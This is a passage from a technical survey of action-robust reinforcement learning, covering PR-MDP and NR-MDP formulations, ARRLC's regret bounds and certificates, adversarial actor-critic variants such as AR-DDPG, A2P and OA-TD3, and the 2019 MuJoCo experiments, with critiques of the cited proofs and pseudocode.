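Suppose that on the last step, going forward has an average reward of 0.8 with a margin of 0.1, and going sideways has an average of 0.3 with a margin of 0.2. With α = 0.1, the upper value of the state is 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.86, and the lower value is 0.9 · 0.7 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.64. The sideways action has the wider margin, but it contributes only 0.04 of the 0.22 gap between the two values because its weight is 0.1. It also gets only about a tenth of the samples in this state, so the learner gathers less data on the action whose errors affect the state's value less.

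The adversary's action b⁻ comes from imperfect estimates and may not be the worst one. The bounds still hold. For the upper value, Q̄(s, b⁻) is at least the true robust value of b⁻, which is at least that of the worst action. For the lower value, b⁻ has the lowest Q̲ of all actions, including the truly worst one, whose Q̲ is no higher than its true value. With high probability, therefore,

V̄ ≥ V⋆ ≥ V^π ≥ V̲,

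where V⋆ is the best robust value and V^π is the worst-case value of the agent's current policy.

The interval from V̲ to V̄ at the start state is the certificate. If it runs from 6.2 to 6.7, the current policy earns at least 6.2 on average against the worst adversary, and no policy can guarantee more than 6.7, so the current policy is within 0.5 of the optimum. At the end of training, ARRLC returns the policy with the narrowest certificate. The certificate applies only to replacement with probability α in the training environment, not to a stronger adversary or a simulator with the wrong dynamics.

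### How many episodes are enough

Regret measures how much the agent's policies fall short over K episodes of training:

Regret(K) = Σ_k [ V⋆(s₁) − V^{π_k}(s₁) ],

where π_k is the agent's policy in episode k and s₁ is the start state. Both terms are worst-case values rather than rewards collected during training. Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Regret(K) = O( √(SAH³K) ι + S²AH³ ι² ), with ι = log(2SAHK/δ).

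The O notation omits constant factors, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. For large K, the first term dominates, so halving the average regret takes four times as many episodes.

A rough calculation explains the H³. At each step, the K visits are spread over SA combinations of state and action, so a typical estimate has an error of about σ√(SA/K), where σ is the standard deviation of the value of the next state. The return lies between 0 and H, so its total variance over the episode is at most H², and the H standard deviations sum to at most H√H. The errors therefore add up to at most about √(SAH³/K) per episode. Bounding σ by H at each step separately would give the looser H²√(SA/K). In ARRLC, the sum must include both players' actions, with weights 1 − α and α, because the simulated adversary makes the executed policy random.

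The proof bounds the sum of all the certificate gaps, and the narrowest gap is no larger than the average. This gives the number of episodes after which the returned policy is within ε of the optimum, where ε is now an accuracy rather than the bound on a perturbation:

K of order SAH³ι²/ε² + S²AH³ι²/ε.

One step of the proof seems to have a gap, because it applies an inequality for a fixed value function to the value of the current policy, which the learner chose using the same data. The usual remedy is a larger margin θ, with an extra term proportional to SH²ι divided by the number of tries. This should leave the order of the bound unchanged, because its second term already allows for an extra factor of S.

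### Comparison with general game solvers

A PR-MDP is a zero-sum Markov game, so general algorithms for such games can also solve it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2020) introduced one, Nash-VI, in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*. It needs on the order of H³SAB/ε² episodes when one player has A actions and the other has B. Nash-VI estimates a value for each pair of actions, which a PR-MDP does not require. If each player has five actions, Nash-VI keeps 25 values per state, while ARRLC keeps 5.

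*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) analyses V-learning, which also avoids pairs of actions. The algorithm stores only the values of states, and each player learns its action probabilities from its own rewards. The number of episodes it needs grows with A rather than A², but also with H⁵.

The table compares these rates for S = 10, A = B = 5 and H = 10, leaving out constants and logarithms. An accuracy of 0.5 is 5% of the largest possible return.

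| Accuracy ε | ARRLC, first term | ARRLC, second term | Nash-VI | V-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200,000 | 1 million | 1 million | 20 million |
| 0.1 | 5 million | 5 million | 25 million | 500 million |
| 0.01 | 500 million | 50 million | 2.5 billion | 50 billion |

At ε = 0.5, ARRLC's first term is a fifth of Nash-VI's, but its second term is five times its first, which brings the full bound to 1.2 million episodes. Liu and colleagues state that the first term is enough once ε is at most H/S, which is 1 here. But by their formula, the two terms are equal at ε = 1/S, or 0.1, and the first is larger only below that. The figures for Nash-VI and V-learning are also leading terms, so the comparison is fairest when ε is small.

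Nash-VI also has a different goal from ARRLC. Its ε limits the sum of both players' shortfalls, so it has to find a good adversary as well as a good agent. The known lower bound for general games is of order H³S(A + B)/ε², or 400,000 episodes at ε = 0.5. ARRLC's advantage may therefore come more from the limitations of the 2020 and 2021 game solvers than from a large difference in difficulty between the problems.

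None of these figures is a realistic training budget. For δ = 0.05 and 200,000 episodes, ι is about 22, and its square is about 490. The proof also multiplies the leading part of the regret by 21√24. Squaring this constant raises 200,000 episodes to about 2 billion, even without the logarithms. The margin θ is similarly cautious, since it contains the term

(24H² + 7H + 7) ι / (3N),

where N is the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state and step. With H = 10 and ι = 22, this term alone exceeds the largest possible return until N is about 1,800. Up to that point, the upper estimate can't rule out any action.

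### What "minimax optimal" means here

Liu and colleagues call ARRLC minimax optimal, meaning that no algorithm can have a better worst-case guarantee, up to constant and logarithmic factors. With α = 0, a PR-MDP is an ordinary MDP, for which every algorithm needs at least on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes in the worst case. ARRLC's leading term has the same order, so its guarantee can't be improved by much if it has to hold for every α, including 0.

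ARRLC's bound is the same for every α and doesn't establish how the difficulty of learning depends on α. At α = 1 the agent's choices have no effect, so every policy is optimal and the agent needs no data. A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that learning can get easier even before α reaches 1. In a one-step problem, a wrong choice lowers the agent's expected reward by only 1 − α times the difference in reward between the best action and the one chosen. To come within ε of the optimum, the agent therefore has to compare rewards only to within ε/(1 − α), which takes about (1 − α)² times as many samples as at α = 0, or a quarter as many at α = 0.5. In longer problems the agent must also learn how much damage the adversary can do in later states, which may offset some of this reduction.

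In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, Liu and colleagues claim that robustness comes "without additional complexity costs". The upper bound supports this for high accuracies, where learning a robust policy takes no more episodes, in order of magnitude, than learning an optimal policy in the hardest ordinary MDPs. It does not establish optimality at a particular α, such as 0.2, which would require a lower bound for that α.

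### A version without a model

ARRLC stores transition frequencies for every step, state and action, and recomputes all its estimates after each episode. Action Robust Q-learning with UCB-Hoeffding (AR-UCBH), also by Liu and colleagues, avoids both. After each step it updates only the action it has just executed. On the t-th visit, it moves the upper estimate a fraction (H + 1)/(H + t) of the way towards

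r + V̄(s′) + √(H³ι/t),

and moves the lower estimate towards the same expression with V̲ and a minus sign. With H = 10, the fraction is 0.1 on the hundredth visit, whereas a plain average would use 0.01. Recent visits count for more because the estimates for the next state have improved in the meantime.

The two values of a state can only move towards each other, and the agent's action in that state changes only if the lower value doesn't get worse. Without this rule, a noisy update could replace a good policy with one that has a weaker guarantee.

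The number of episodes is of order SAH⁵ι/ε² + SAH²/ε. In the example with ε = 0.5, the first term is 20 million, the same as for V-learning and 100 times ARRLC's, and the second is 10,000. AR-UCBH saves memory and computation per episode but has a much weaker guarantee for long episodes. This weakness may not be inherent to model-free methods, because one such method already matches the H³ lower bound for ordinary MDPs.

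### Experiments on a cliff and a pendulum

Liu and colleagues tested ARRLC with H = 100 on two standard tasks: the Cliff Walking grid, this time with 4 rows and 12 columns, and a simulated cart that balances a pole and earns 1 for every step the pole stays upright. They trained all policies without disturbances and used α = 0.2 for ARRLC. In testing, an outside disturbance replaced each action with probability p. The replacement was either a random action or a fixed one, which was a step down on the grid and a 0.5-newton push to the left on the cart. Each result is an average over 100 episodes.

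The main baseline was ORLC, an algorithm that has a similar structure to ARRLC and also produces certificates but ignores adversaries. Liu and colleagues report that ARRLC earned much more reward overall than ORLC under the perturbations, though they present the results as curves, without a table of scores. ARRLC also converged faster than the robust method of Klima and colleagues.

The first comparison tests robustness better because the two algorithms explore in similar ways. In the second, ARRLC's speed may not come from how it handles the adversary, because it also learns a model and explores deliberately, which usually saves data in ordinary MDPs too.

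The fixed disturbances are also weaker than the adversary in the theorem. Beside the cliff, a step down is close to the worst action, but it is harmless in most of the grid, and a push to the left sometimes helps steady the pole. The tests show that the policies tolerate these disturbances, but they don't measure the policies' worst-case value.

The experiments also do not test the sample bound. Suppose the grid's rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and the required accuracy is one fall, so that ε = 1. With 48 cells and 4 actions, the two terms of the bound add up to about 9.4 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Training took about 5 seconds per 100 episodes on one processor core, so 9.4 billion episodes would take about 15 years. The theorem gives no bound for the pendulum because it assumes finitely many states and actions, while the pole's angle and the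 cart's force vary continuously.

### Newer bounds for uncertain transitions

The 2025 theorems of Nie and colleagues concern exact backups and do not bound the number of samples needed. Other work from 2025 and 2026 gives sample bounds for robust MDPs in which nature chooses the transitions. In these problems the learner may never see the worst case during training. He, Liu and colleagues point out in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* that most earlier studies avoid exploration by assuming either a simulator that the learner can query for any state and action or a data set that already covers the states it will meet after training. They study learning through interaction instead. Such learning is easier in a PR-MDP because the adversary uses the same actions as the agent, so the learner can produce the worst case itself.

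Another difference involves rare events. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) studies sets of transition models within a fixed Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. One of its lower bounds uses two models that differ only in which of two actions has a rare outcome of probability p. If the learner tries each action at most 1/(4p) times, it has at least a 75% chance of never seeing that outcome. It then cannot tell which model it is in, and in at least one of them it picks the wrong action with probability at least 3/8. For p = 0.001, 250 tries of each action are therefore too few.

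Overlooking a rare outcome can cause a large error in an action's estimated value under such a set, because nature can make that outcome more likely. In a PR-MDP each action's outcome probabilities are fixed, so missing a one-in-a-thousand outcome changes the estimate by at most a thousandth of the remaining return.

*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers agents that maximise their long-run reward per step. Its sample bound depends explicitly on the uncertainty level σ, which limits how far nature can change the transitions. In simulations, the number of samples of each action needed for a 95% chance of finding a policy within ε of the optimum was consistent with the predicted rates. A similar bound in terms of α would show how the difficulty of a PR-MDP changes with the adversary's strength.

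## Deep actor-critic algorithms

A walking robot's joint angles and torques vary continuously, so no table can hold a value for every state and action. Tessler and colleagues therefore replace the tables of Soft PR-PI with neural networks. They build on Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic algorithm that Lillicrap and colleagues published in 2015. In an actor-critic algorithm, one network (the actor, here the agent's policy) outputs actions and another (the critic) estimates their value.

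In DDPG, the agent's network μ reads the state s and outputs a single action μ(s). Every transition, consisting of a state s, an executed action u, a reward r and a next state s′, goes into a replay buffer, and the algorithm trains on random batches from this buffer. For each transition it computes a target

y = r + γ Q⁻(s′, μ⁻(s′))

and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error (y − Q(s, u))². The minus signs mark target networks, which are copies that follow the trained networks slowly. Without them, each update would also move the target, which can make training unstable.

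The agent learns from the slope of the critic. If a slightly larger torque would raise Q, the update changes the network's weights θ so that it outputs a slightly larger torque. In symbols, the average return J changes with the weights at the rate

∇_θ J = E[ ∇_θ μ(s) ∇_u Q(s, u) ], with u = μ(s).

The network always outputs the same action in a given state, so the algorithm adds random noise to try out others.

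### One critic for two players

Action-Robust DDPG (AR-DDPG) adds a third network, μ̄, for the adversary. It still needs only one critic, because the environment responds to the executed action regardless of which network chose it. The critic estimates Q for the joint policy, so its estimates account for the adversary's interference from the next step onwards.

| | PR-MDP | NR-MDP |
|---|---|---|
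| Executed action | μ(s) with probability 1 − α, otherwise μ̄(s) | (1 − α)μ(s) + αμ̄(s) |
| Critic target | r + γ[(1 − α)Q⁻(s′, μ⁻(s′)) + αQ⁻(s′, μ̄⁻(s′))] | r + γQ⁻(s′, (1 − α)μ⁻(s′) + αμ̄⁻(s′)) |
| Agent's gradient | (1 − α)E[∇_θ μ(s) ∇_u Q(s, u)] at u = μ(s) | the same, at the mixed action |
| Adversary's gradient | αE[∇_θ̄ μ̄(s) ∇_u Q(s, u)] at u = μ̄(s) | the same, at the mixed action |

The PR-MDP target averages the values of both possible next actions instead of sampling one. With α = 0.1, sampling would include the adversary's action only one time in ten, whereas the average includes it in every update.

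The gradients come from Proposition 5, which extends the DDPG gradient to two players. In the NR-MDP, the factors 1 − α and α follow from the chain rule. If the agent's output rises by 0.01, the executed action rises by 0.01(1 − α), and the slope of Q at the executed action determines what this is worth. In the PR-MDP, the value of a state is

(1 − α) Q(s, μ(s)) + α Q(s, μ̄(s)).

Changing the agent's weights affects the first term directly. It affects the second only through the agent's actions in later states, and each of those states adds its own term to the gradient. The expectation in the table sums these terms over the states that the joint policy visits. The proof assumes that rewards, transition probabilities and both policies vary smoothly.

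In the PR-MDP, the agent's gradient in a given state does not contain the adversary's action in that state, so the two players affect each other only through the critic. For example, once the critic has learned that the adversary can push a robot off a narrow route, it assigns a lower value to actions that lead onto that route, and the agent's updates begin to move its policy away from them. In the NR-MDP, the adversary's current action also enters the agent's gradient directly, so the agent can respond to a change in the adversary before the critic has learned anything new.

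The factors 1 − α and α, which scale the agent's and the adversary's gradients, may matter less than they seem to. According to Kamalaruban and colleagues, Tessler and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so a constant factor cancels. With α = 0.1, the adversary's steps are about as large as the agent's, although the factor on its gradient is nine times smaller.

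### When both gradients vanish

The shared mixed action has a side effect in the NR-MDP. The example and calculation below follow from Proposition 5 but are not in the paper.

Suppose the critic's estimate in some state is Q(s, u) = −(u − 0.5)², so the best executed action is 0.5. Let α = 0.1, and let the agent output 0.5 and the adversary −1. In the PR-MDP, the slope at the agent's action is zero, so its output does not change. In the NR-MDP, the mixed action is 0.35 and the slope there is 0.3. The agent raises its output until the mixed action reaches 0.5, which happens when its output is 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.667.

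The slope is now zero for both players, so gradient updates leave both actions unchanged. The adversary could still switch to 1, which would move the executed action to 0.7 and give the agent a loss of 0.04. The robust choice for the agent is 0.556, which limits the loss to 0.01. Training has instead led the agent to correct for one particular adversary, which the NR-MDP makes possible.

This resting point is also stable. Let g be the slope of Q at the mixed action, and suppose that both players take gradient steps of the same rate directly on their outputs. The agent moves its output by (1 − α)g and the adversary by −αg, so the mixed action moves by

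(1 − α)² g − α² g = (1 − 2α) g.

For any α below one half, the mixed action moves towards a maximum of the critic's value estimate, and the adversary only slows it down. With α = 0.1, the two networks behave like an ordinary DDPG agent that learns at 80% of the normal speed.

In real training, the agent cannot cancel the perturbation once its own output reaches a limit, and because its network shares weights across states, it may be unable to make the right correction in each of them. The calculation still gives a reason to doubt that a trained NR-MDP adversary is close to the worst one. A PR-MDP adversary doesn't stall in this way, because its gradient uses the slope at its own action.

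### The training loop

With the necessary corrections, AR-DDPG runs as follows:

1. Start with random weights for the agent, the adversary and the critic, a target copy of each, and an empty replay buffer.
2. Observe the state, compute the executed action from the table above, add exploration noise, and execute the result.
3. Store the state, the noisy executed action, the reward and the next state in the buffer.
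4. Repeat N times: draw a batch, move the agent's weights in the direction of its gradient, and move the critic's weights to reduce the average of (y − Q(s, u))².
5. Draw another batch and move the adversary's weights once against its gradient.
6. Move each target copy a small fraction of the way towards its trained network, and return to step 2.

The published pseudocode differs from this in several places. Its critic loss squares the target without subtracting the current estimate Q(s, u). Read literally, this would train the critic to make the future value cancel the reward. The adversary's update has the same sign as the agent's, so both players would try to raise the return. The critic target uses the agent's network with the adversary's weights, and it does not specify the target copy of the critic, although the loop maintains one. All the loops close after the adversary's update, so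 both players would take the same number of steps, whereas the main text describes N agent steps followed by one adversary step.

Exploration noise can be added to the executed action or to the weights of both players' networks. With the second method, called parameter-space noise, each player follows a consistent but slightly altered policy for a while. In both cases, the replay buffer stores the action that the environment received, including any noise, so the critic learns from correct pairs of action and outcome.

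Since the target contains the adversary's action, the critic can also learn from data that the agent collected alone, which Tessler and colleagues tried as a separate variant. The robot then avoids the adversary's worst actions during training, but the PR-MDP critic has little data about them. If the agent brakes in a state where the adversary would accelerate, the buffer may contain no example of accelerating there, and the critic has to extrapolate. The problem is smaller in the NR-MDP because the mixed action stays close to the agent's own.

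### Departures from the theory

The convergence guarantee of Soft PR-PI does not apply to AR-DDPG. It is hard to tell when a neural network agent has finished learning, so AR-DDPG trains the agent for N gradient steps instead of solving its MDP fully. If N is small, the adversary responds to an agent that is still adapting to an earlier version of the adversary.

Both players are also deterministic networks, so the agent cannot learn to randomise, although the best policy in an NR-MDP may require it.

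The adversary's update also differs, though less obviously. A Frank-Wolfe step finds the action with the lowest Q anywhere in the range and moves some probability onto it, while a gradient step moves the adversary's single action slightly in the direction that lowers Q. If Q has a shallow dip near the current action and a deep one at the far end of the range, the Frank-Wolfe step finds the deep dip, but gradient steps settle in the shallow one. The network adversary may therefore be weaker than the one in the theorem, even if the critic is exact.

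The critic is not exact. It is trained on only some states and actions, and both players search for actions where its estimate is extreme, which may be where it is wrong. Like ordinary DDPG, AR-DDPG also averages its gradients over the states in the buffer, many of which come from older policies, while Proposition 5 uses the states that the current joint policy visits.

### Noisy updates for both players

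Kamalaruban and colleagues analyse a small game in which gradient training stalls much as in the NR-MDP example above. The agent chooses θ, the adversary chooses ω, and the payoff is

θω − θ²ω².

The agent's gradient is ω(1 − 2θω) and the adversary's is θ(1 − 2θω), so both vanish wherever θω = ½. The payoff there is ¼. The adversary could reduce it to 0 by choosing ω = 0, but because its gradient is zero, a gradient update won't move it there. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that if the players start with θω above ½ and follow their gradients continuously, they end up on the curve θω = ½ and never reach the equilibrium at θ = ω = 0. The same holds for extra-gradient training, in which each player looks one step ahead before updating.

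The random noise that they add to every gradient step lets the players leave such points. In the two-player DDPG version, each network takes K steps of the form

θ ← θ + η ∇_θ J + √(2η) σ ξ,

where η is the step size, σ is the noise level and ξ is a fresh random vector with a standard normal distribution. The adversary's steps have a minus sign before the gradient. During these K steps each player treats the other as fixed. The algorithm keeps a running average of the weights along the way and then moves the actual weights part of the way towards that average. The critic, its target and the gradients are those of AR-DDPG for the NR-MDP.

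The schedules for K and σ determine how closely the method follows this idea in practice. K rises from 1 to 15 over about 271,000 updates. Training lasts 500,000 environment steps, so with one update per environment step, each player would take about nine gradient steps per update on average. The noise is multiplied by 1 − 5·10⁻⁵ at each update and falls below 1% of its initial level after about 92,000 updates. For most of training, the method is therefore close to ordinary gradient training with averaged steps.

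The theory is similarly limited. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that two noisy steps from a stalled point bring the players closer to equilibrium on average, but the proof sets σ to 1, while the robot experiments start with σ no higher than 0.01. The algorithm also returns the last pair of networks rather than a distribution over networks, so the trained agent is still deterministic.

They also adapted the method to other actor-critic algorithms and tested a version that needs less computation, training the agent alone with noisy steps and no adversary. This version serves as a check because any robustness it shows must come from the noise.

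### A strength that changes during training

AR-DDPG requires the designer to choose α before training. A large α may harm clean performance, and the agent may learn little from a small one, so finding a good value can take several training runs per task. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (Liu, Kuang and Wang, 2024) introduces A2P, which tries to avoid this search by adjusting the perturbation strength during a single run. A2P builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a stochastic policy and rewards it for staying random.

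The executed action is the NR-MDP mixture, with α replaced by a changing strength α_j. After computing the distance d between the agent's action and the adversary's, A2P compares it with a running average D of earlier distances and sets

α_j = α_{j−1} + c · sgn(D − d) · σ(|D − d|).

Here c is a fixed learning rate, sgn is +1 or −1 depending on the sign, and σ is now a function that converts the size of the difference into the size of the step. The strength stays between 0 and 1.

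The formula contradicts its description. According to the text, A2P weakens the attack when the two actions are close, but in the formula, a distance below the average makes D − d positive, which strengthens the attack.

In an NR-MDP, the perturbation has size α times the distance between the actions. The formula raises α when the distance shrinks, which tends to keep the perturbation at a steady size. The rule in the text lowers α when the distance shrinks, so both factors decrease and the perturbation fades. Anyone reproducing the method has to find out which version the experiments used.

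In both versions, the strength responds to changes in the distance rather than to its size. If the distance drops and then stays low, the running average falls to match it and the strength stops changing, whatever its value. If σ is the usual sigmoid function, it is never below ½ for nonnegative inputs, so even a tiny difference moves the strength by at least c/2. The choice of c then matters a good deal, so the designer still has a setting to tune.

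Liu, Kuang and Wang prove that the critic's backup converges for any fixed policy and any fixed strength between 0 and 1. The proof does not cover training in which the strength, the agent and the adversary all change. It is also unclear which worst case the final policy prepares for, because the agent has faced many strengths and the last one may not be the most important.

### A worst-case critic in place of an adversary

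Nie and colleagues drop the adversary's network. Their algorithm, OA-TD3, combines OA-PI with Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3), an improved form of DDPG. Because an agent that maximises Q tends to find actions whose value the critic overestimates, TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target. It also updates the agent less often than the critics and adds a little noise to the target action.

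OA-TD3 keeps both of these critics, which estimate the return without an adversary, and adds a third, Q_adv, for the return under the worst perturbations. Its target is

y_adv = r + γ min_δ Q⁻_adv(s′, a′ + δ),

where a′ is the target action and δ stays within the additive bound ε. The agent collects data with its own actions plus exploration noise, so no adversary ever acts in the environment.

To find the worst δ, OA-TD3 uses projected gradient descent, a standard way to construct attacks on neural networks. It repeats

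δ ← clip( δ − (ε/K) · sign(∇_δ Q_adv(s, μ(s) + δ)), −ε, ε )

for K = 15 to 20 steps. (The published formula has a plus sign, which would search for the most helpful perturbation.) With ε = 0.2 and K = 20, each step changes every motor command by 0.01, and the clipping keeps δ within its bound.

Using only the sign of the slope suits this problem because the agent trains to reach a peak of Q, where the slope is nearly zero. Steps proportional to the slope would be tiny there, but the sign gives a full step unless the slope is exactly zero. The search still only goes downhill from where it starts, so it can miss the worst case. If the value drops gently to the right of the agent's action and steeply to the left, but downhill at the starting point is to the right, the search ends on the gentle side and underestimates the worst-case drop.

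The critic may also be unreliable where the search ends. For the simulated two-legged walker, with six motors and ε = 0.2, the search ends with every command shifted by the full 0.2 if the slopes keep their signs. The exploration noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the chance that it shifts all six commands at least that far in the right directions is about one in seven billion. The buffer may contain similar actions from older policies, but otherwise Q_adv has to extrapolate. Because the search favors low values, it can also pick actions whose values the critic underestimates, which makes the worst case seem too severe.

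### Balancing two objectives

The agent's objective in OA-TD3 is

ω Q(s, μ(s)) + (1 − ω) Q_adv(s, μ(s) + δ⋆),

where δ⋆ is the perturbation that the search found, and the weight ω sets the balance between clean and worst-case performance. Nie and colleagues set ω between 0.4 and 0.6, depending on the task.

Suppose a risky action is worth 10 without an adversary and 4 in the worst case, while a cautious action is worth 8 and 7.8. At ω = 0.5, the objective is 7 for the risky action and 7.9 for the cautious one. The risky action scores higher only if ω exceeds about 0.66.

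In the PR-MDP, α is the probability that the adversary acts at each step, so a single trajectory can include both perturbed and unperturbed steps. In OA-TD3, ω instead weights an average of two critics, one estimating the value with no perturbations and the other the value with a perturbation at every step. When ω is above 0, the agent no longer solves the AA-MDP, so the theorems for OA-PI do not apply to the resulting policy.

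The two parts of the objective can also demand opposite changes to the network. Nie and colleagues call their gradients g₁ and g₂ conflicting if the inner product g₁ · g₂ is negative. OA-TD3 then removes from each gradient the part that works against the other:

g₁ becomes g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂, and g₂ changes in the same way.

For example, let the clean gradient be (1, 0) and the worst-case gradient (−3, 3), with ω = 0.5. Their plain average is (−1, 1.5), which would lower clean performance because the worst-case gradient is much larger. After the projection, the gradients are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 3), and their average is (0.25, 1.75). A small step in this direction improves both objectives as estimated by the critics.

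The projection also weakens the effect of ω. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, both projections are zero and training stops. With a plain weighted sum, training would continue until the agent reached the balance that ω specifies. Gradients are unlikely to be exactly opposite in a network with thousands of parameters, but when they are nearly opposite, the updates become small and the final policy may depend on the initial parameters.

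### A version for random policies

OA-PPO applies the idea to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a stochastic policy. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy and estimates the advantage A(s, a) of each action, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and limits how far each update can change their probabilities.

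OA-PPO replaces the advantage with

ω A(s, a) + (1 − ω) Q_adv(s, a + δ⋆).

The agent maximises the resulting objective, as the main text correctly states, but the pseudocode has a minimum instead. Nie and colleagues consider gradient projection unnecessary here.

The two terms are on different scales. An advantage is positive for good actions and negative for bad ones, whereas Q_adv is a whole return. Suppose two actions have advantages of 5 and −5 and both have a Q_adv of 300. At ω = 0.5 their weights are 152.5 and 147.5, so sampling either action pushes its probability up. The part common to both weights averages out over many samples, but it adds noise, and PPO's limit on each update can interfere with the averaging. Subtracting the average of Q_adv in each state would avoid this. The published formula doesn't do so, although an implementation might rescale the weights.

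In the update above, δ⋆ is the worst perturbation for the sampled action. The agent therefore trains against an adversary that sees this action before choosing a perturbation, unlike the adversary in the AA-MDP. Randomising doesn't help against such an adversary, so the agent has no reason to learn a policy like the earlier coin toss, even though a stochastic policy network could in principle represent it.

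### Adversaries, critics and cost

| Design | Adversary in training | Critic | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-DDPG, PR-MDP | Network that replaces the action with probability α | One, for the joint policy | One more network, with one update per N agent updates |
| AR-DDPG, NR-MDP | Network that mixes its action in with weight α | One, for the joint policy | The same |
| Two-player DDPG with noisy steps | NR-MDP network with noisy, averaged updates | One, for the joint policy | One more network, and up to 15 gradient steps per update for each player |
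| A2P | NR-MDP network with a changing strength | SAC critic, for the mixed action | One more network and the strength rule |
| OA-TD3 | None, only a search for δ of 15–20 steps | Two ordinary critics and Q_adv | 2.6 to 2.9 times the training time of TD3 |
| OA-PPO | None, only a search for δ of 15–20 steps | Ordinary value network and Q_adv | 1.8 to 1.9 times the training time of PPO |

For the same number of environment steps on the walker, for instance, TD3 took 1.87 hours and OA-TD3 took 5.41. Nie and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the search for δ, whose steps must run one after another. They also report that their agents need fewer environment steps to match the ordinary algorithm's clean performance. Measured by the time taken to reach that performance, OA-TD3 was between 10% and 44% slower than TD3 on three tasks, while OA-PPO was slightly faster than PPO on one task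 and 34% slower on another.

OA-PI was meant to save extra samples, which matters when a method trains a new adversary to completion for every version of the agent. The saving matters less for AR-DDPG, where both players learn from the same buffer and the adversary's updates require no additional steps in the environment. The published times do not include AR-DDPG, so they can't be used to tell which approach is faster. For a robot that learns on real hardware, a more important difference may be that OA-TD3 and OA-PPO never execute an action chosen to do harm.

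## The 2019 experiments on simulated robots

Tessler and colleagues tested AR-DDPG in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers often use to compare control algorithms. They tuned the algorithm's settings on one task, Hopper-v2, in which a one-legged robot must hop forwards. They then tested whether the same settings worked on other MuJoCo tasks.

The tuning covered α values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, and 2, 5, 10 or 20 agent updates for each adversary update. It also compared exploration with no noise, with parameter-space noise, and with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, a random disturbance to the action that pushes in a similar direction for several steps. For each configuration, Tessler and colleagues trained with five random seeds and ran each final policy for 100 episodes. The baseline was ordinary DDPG with parameter-space noise, which had performed best in their experiments.

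### Changed masses and random actions

The main evaluations used two kinds of disturbance instead of the trained adversary. One test changed the robot's mass to values not used in training. The other replaced the agent's action with a random one, with a fixed probability at each step.

The theory predicts different results for the two tests. At α = 0.1, the PR-MDP's worst-case guarantee covers random replacement on up to 10% of steps, but not a change of mass. The NR-MDP's guarantee covers some extra mass, at least for the sliding body considered earlier, but not random replacement, which can turn a full forward command into full reverse in a single step. Tessler and colleagues expected a similar split.

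Trained networks only approximate the exact solutions, but if the theory explained the results, each kind of agent should still have had its clearest advantage in the test that matched its training.

### Results on Hopper and the other tasks

In the tuning runs on Hopper, the PR-MDP behaved more predictably than the NR-MDP, even though the runs used changed masses, which should have suited the NR-MDP. The PR-MDP's performance peaked at an α between 0.1 and 0.15. Tessler and colleagues could not identify a clear effect of any setting on the NR-MDP. It was often competitive, but slight changes to the settings could alter its performance radically.

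For the PR-MDP, the researchers chose α = 0.1, parameter-space noise and ten agent updates per adversary update. Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise had done better in some configurations, but they chose parameter-space noise because it was more stable. They preferred the lower α because it gives the adversary less control. For the NR-MDP, they chose α = 0.1, Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise and one agent update per adversary update, although their list of tested ratios starts at two.

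Choosing the best of many configurations makes its performance look better than it is. Suppose that 20 configurations (five values of α and four update ratios) are equally good, and that single training runs vary with a standard deviation of 500 points. The best five-run average will be about 420 points above the true average by luck alone. The Hopper results are therefore weak evidence for the chosen settings. The other tasks are a fairer test because they were not used to choose the settings.

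On most tasks, both kinds of agent beat the baseline when random actions replaced some of their own. They also did better with no disturbance, which Tessler and colleagues call surprising. The PR-MDP agent beat the NR-MDP agent on Hopper but not on every task. The paper presents the scores as graphs, without a table of averages, and its stated conclusions are about which method did better rather than by how much.

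The clearest failure was on InvertedPendulum, in which a cart balances a pole. The PR-MDP agent did worse there than ordinary DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit this task, or that an adversary with α = 0.1 may be too strong for it.

A rough calculation makes the second explanation plausible. Suppose the pole always falls when the adversary controls three steps in a row. This first happens after about 1,100 steps on average with α = 0.1, and after about 8,400 with α = 0.05. An agent that rarely keeps the pole up for long has little chance to learn how, so a moderate change in α can make a large difference. Lee and Lee's later experiments with a cart and pole fit this pattern, since both of their action-robust agents performed much worse than ordinary DDPG even without a disturbance.

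### Collecting data without the adversary

An adversary affects training in two ways. It changes the data by choosing or altering some of the executed actions, and it changes the critic's target, which is computed as if the interference will continue. To separate these effects, Tessler and colleagues trained agents that collected data without the adversary but kept the robust updates.

The NR-MDP agent kept most of its improvement when the adversary did not act during data collection, so the gain came mainly from the robust updates. The adversary's actions added only a little stability. The PR-MDP agent needed both the robust updates and the adversary's actions to improve.

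This fits the earlier point about missing data. When the agent acts alone, the PR-MDP critic gets few examples of the adversary's actions, whereas in the NR-MDP the executed action stays close to the agent's own even when the adversary perturbs it.

### Giving the adversary more updates

In their other follow-up test, Tessler and colleagues reversed the update ratio, so that the adversary took several update steps for each one the agent took. They treat the usual schedule as approximating the problem in which the adversary commits first, and the reversed schedule as approximating the one in which the agent commits first. The order should not matter in the PR-MDP, by Proposition 1, but in the NR-MDP a deterministic agent may do worse when it commits first, by Proposition 4.

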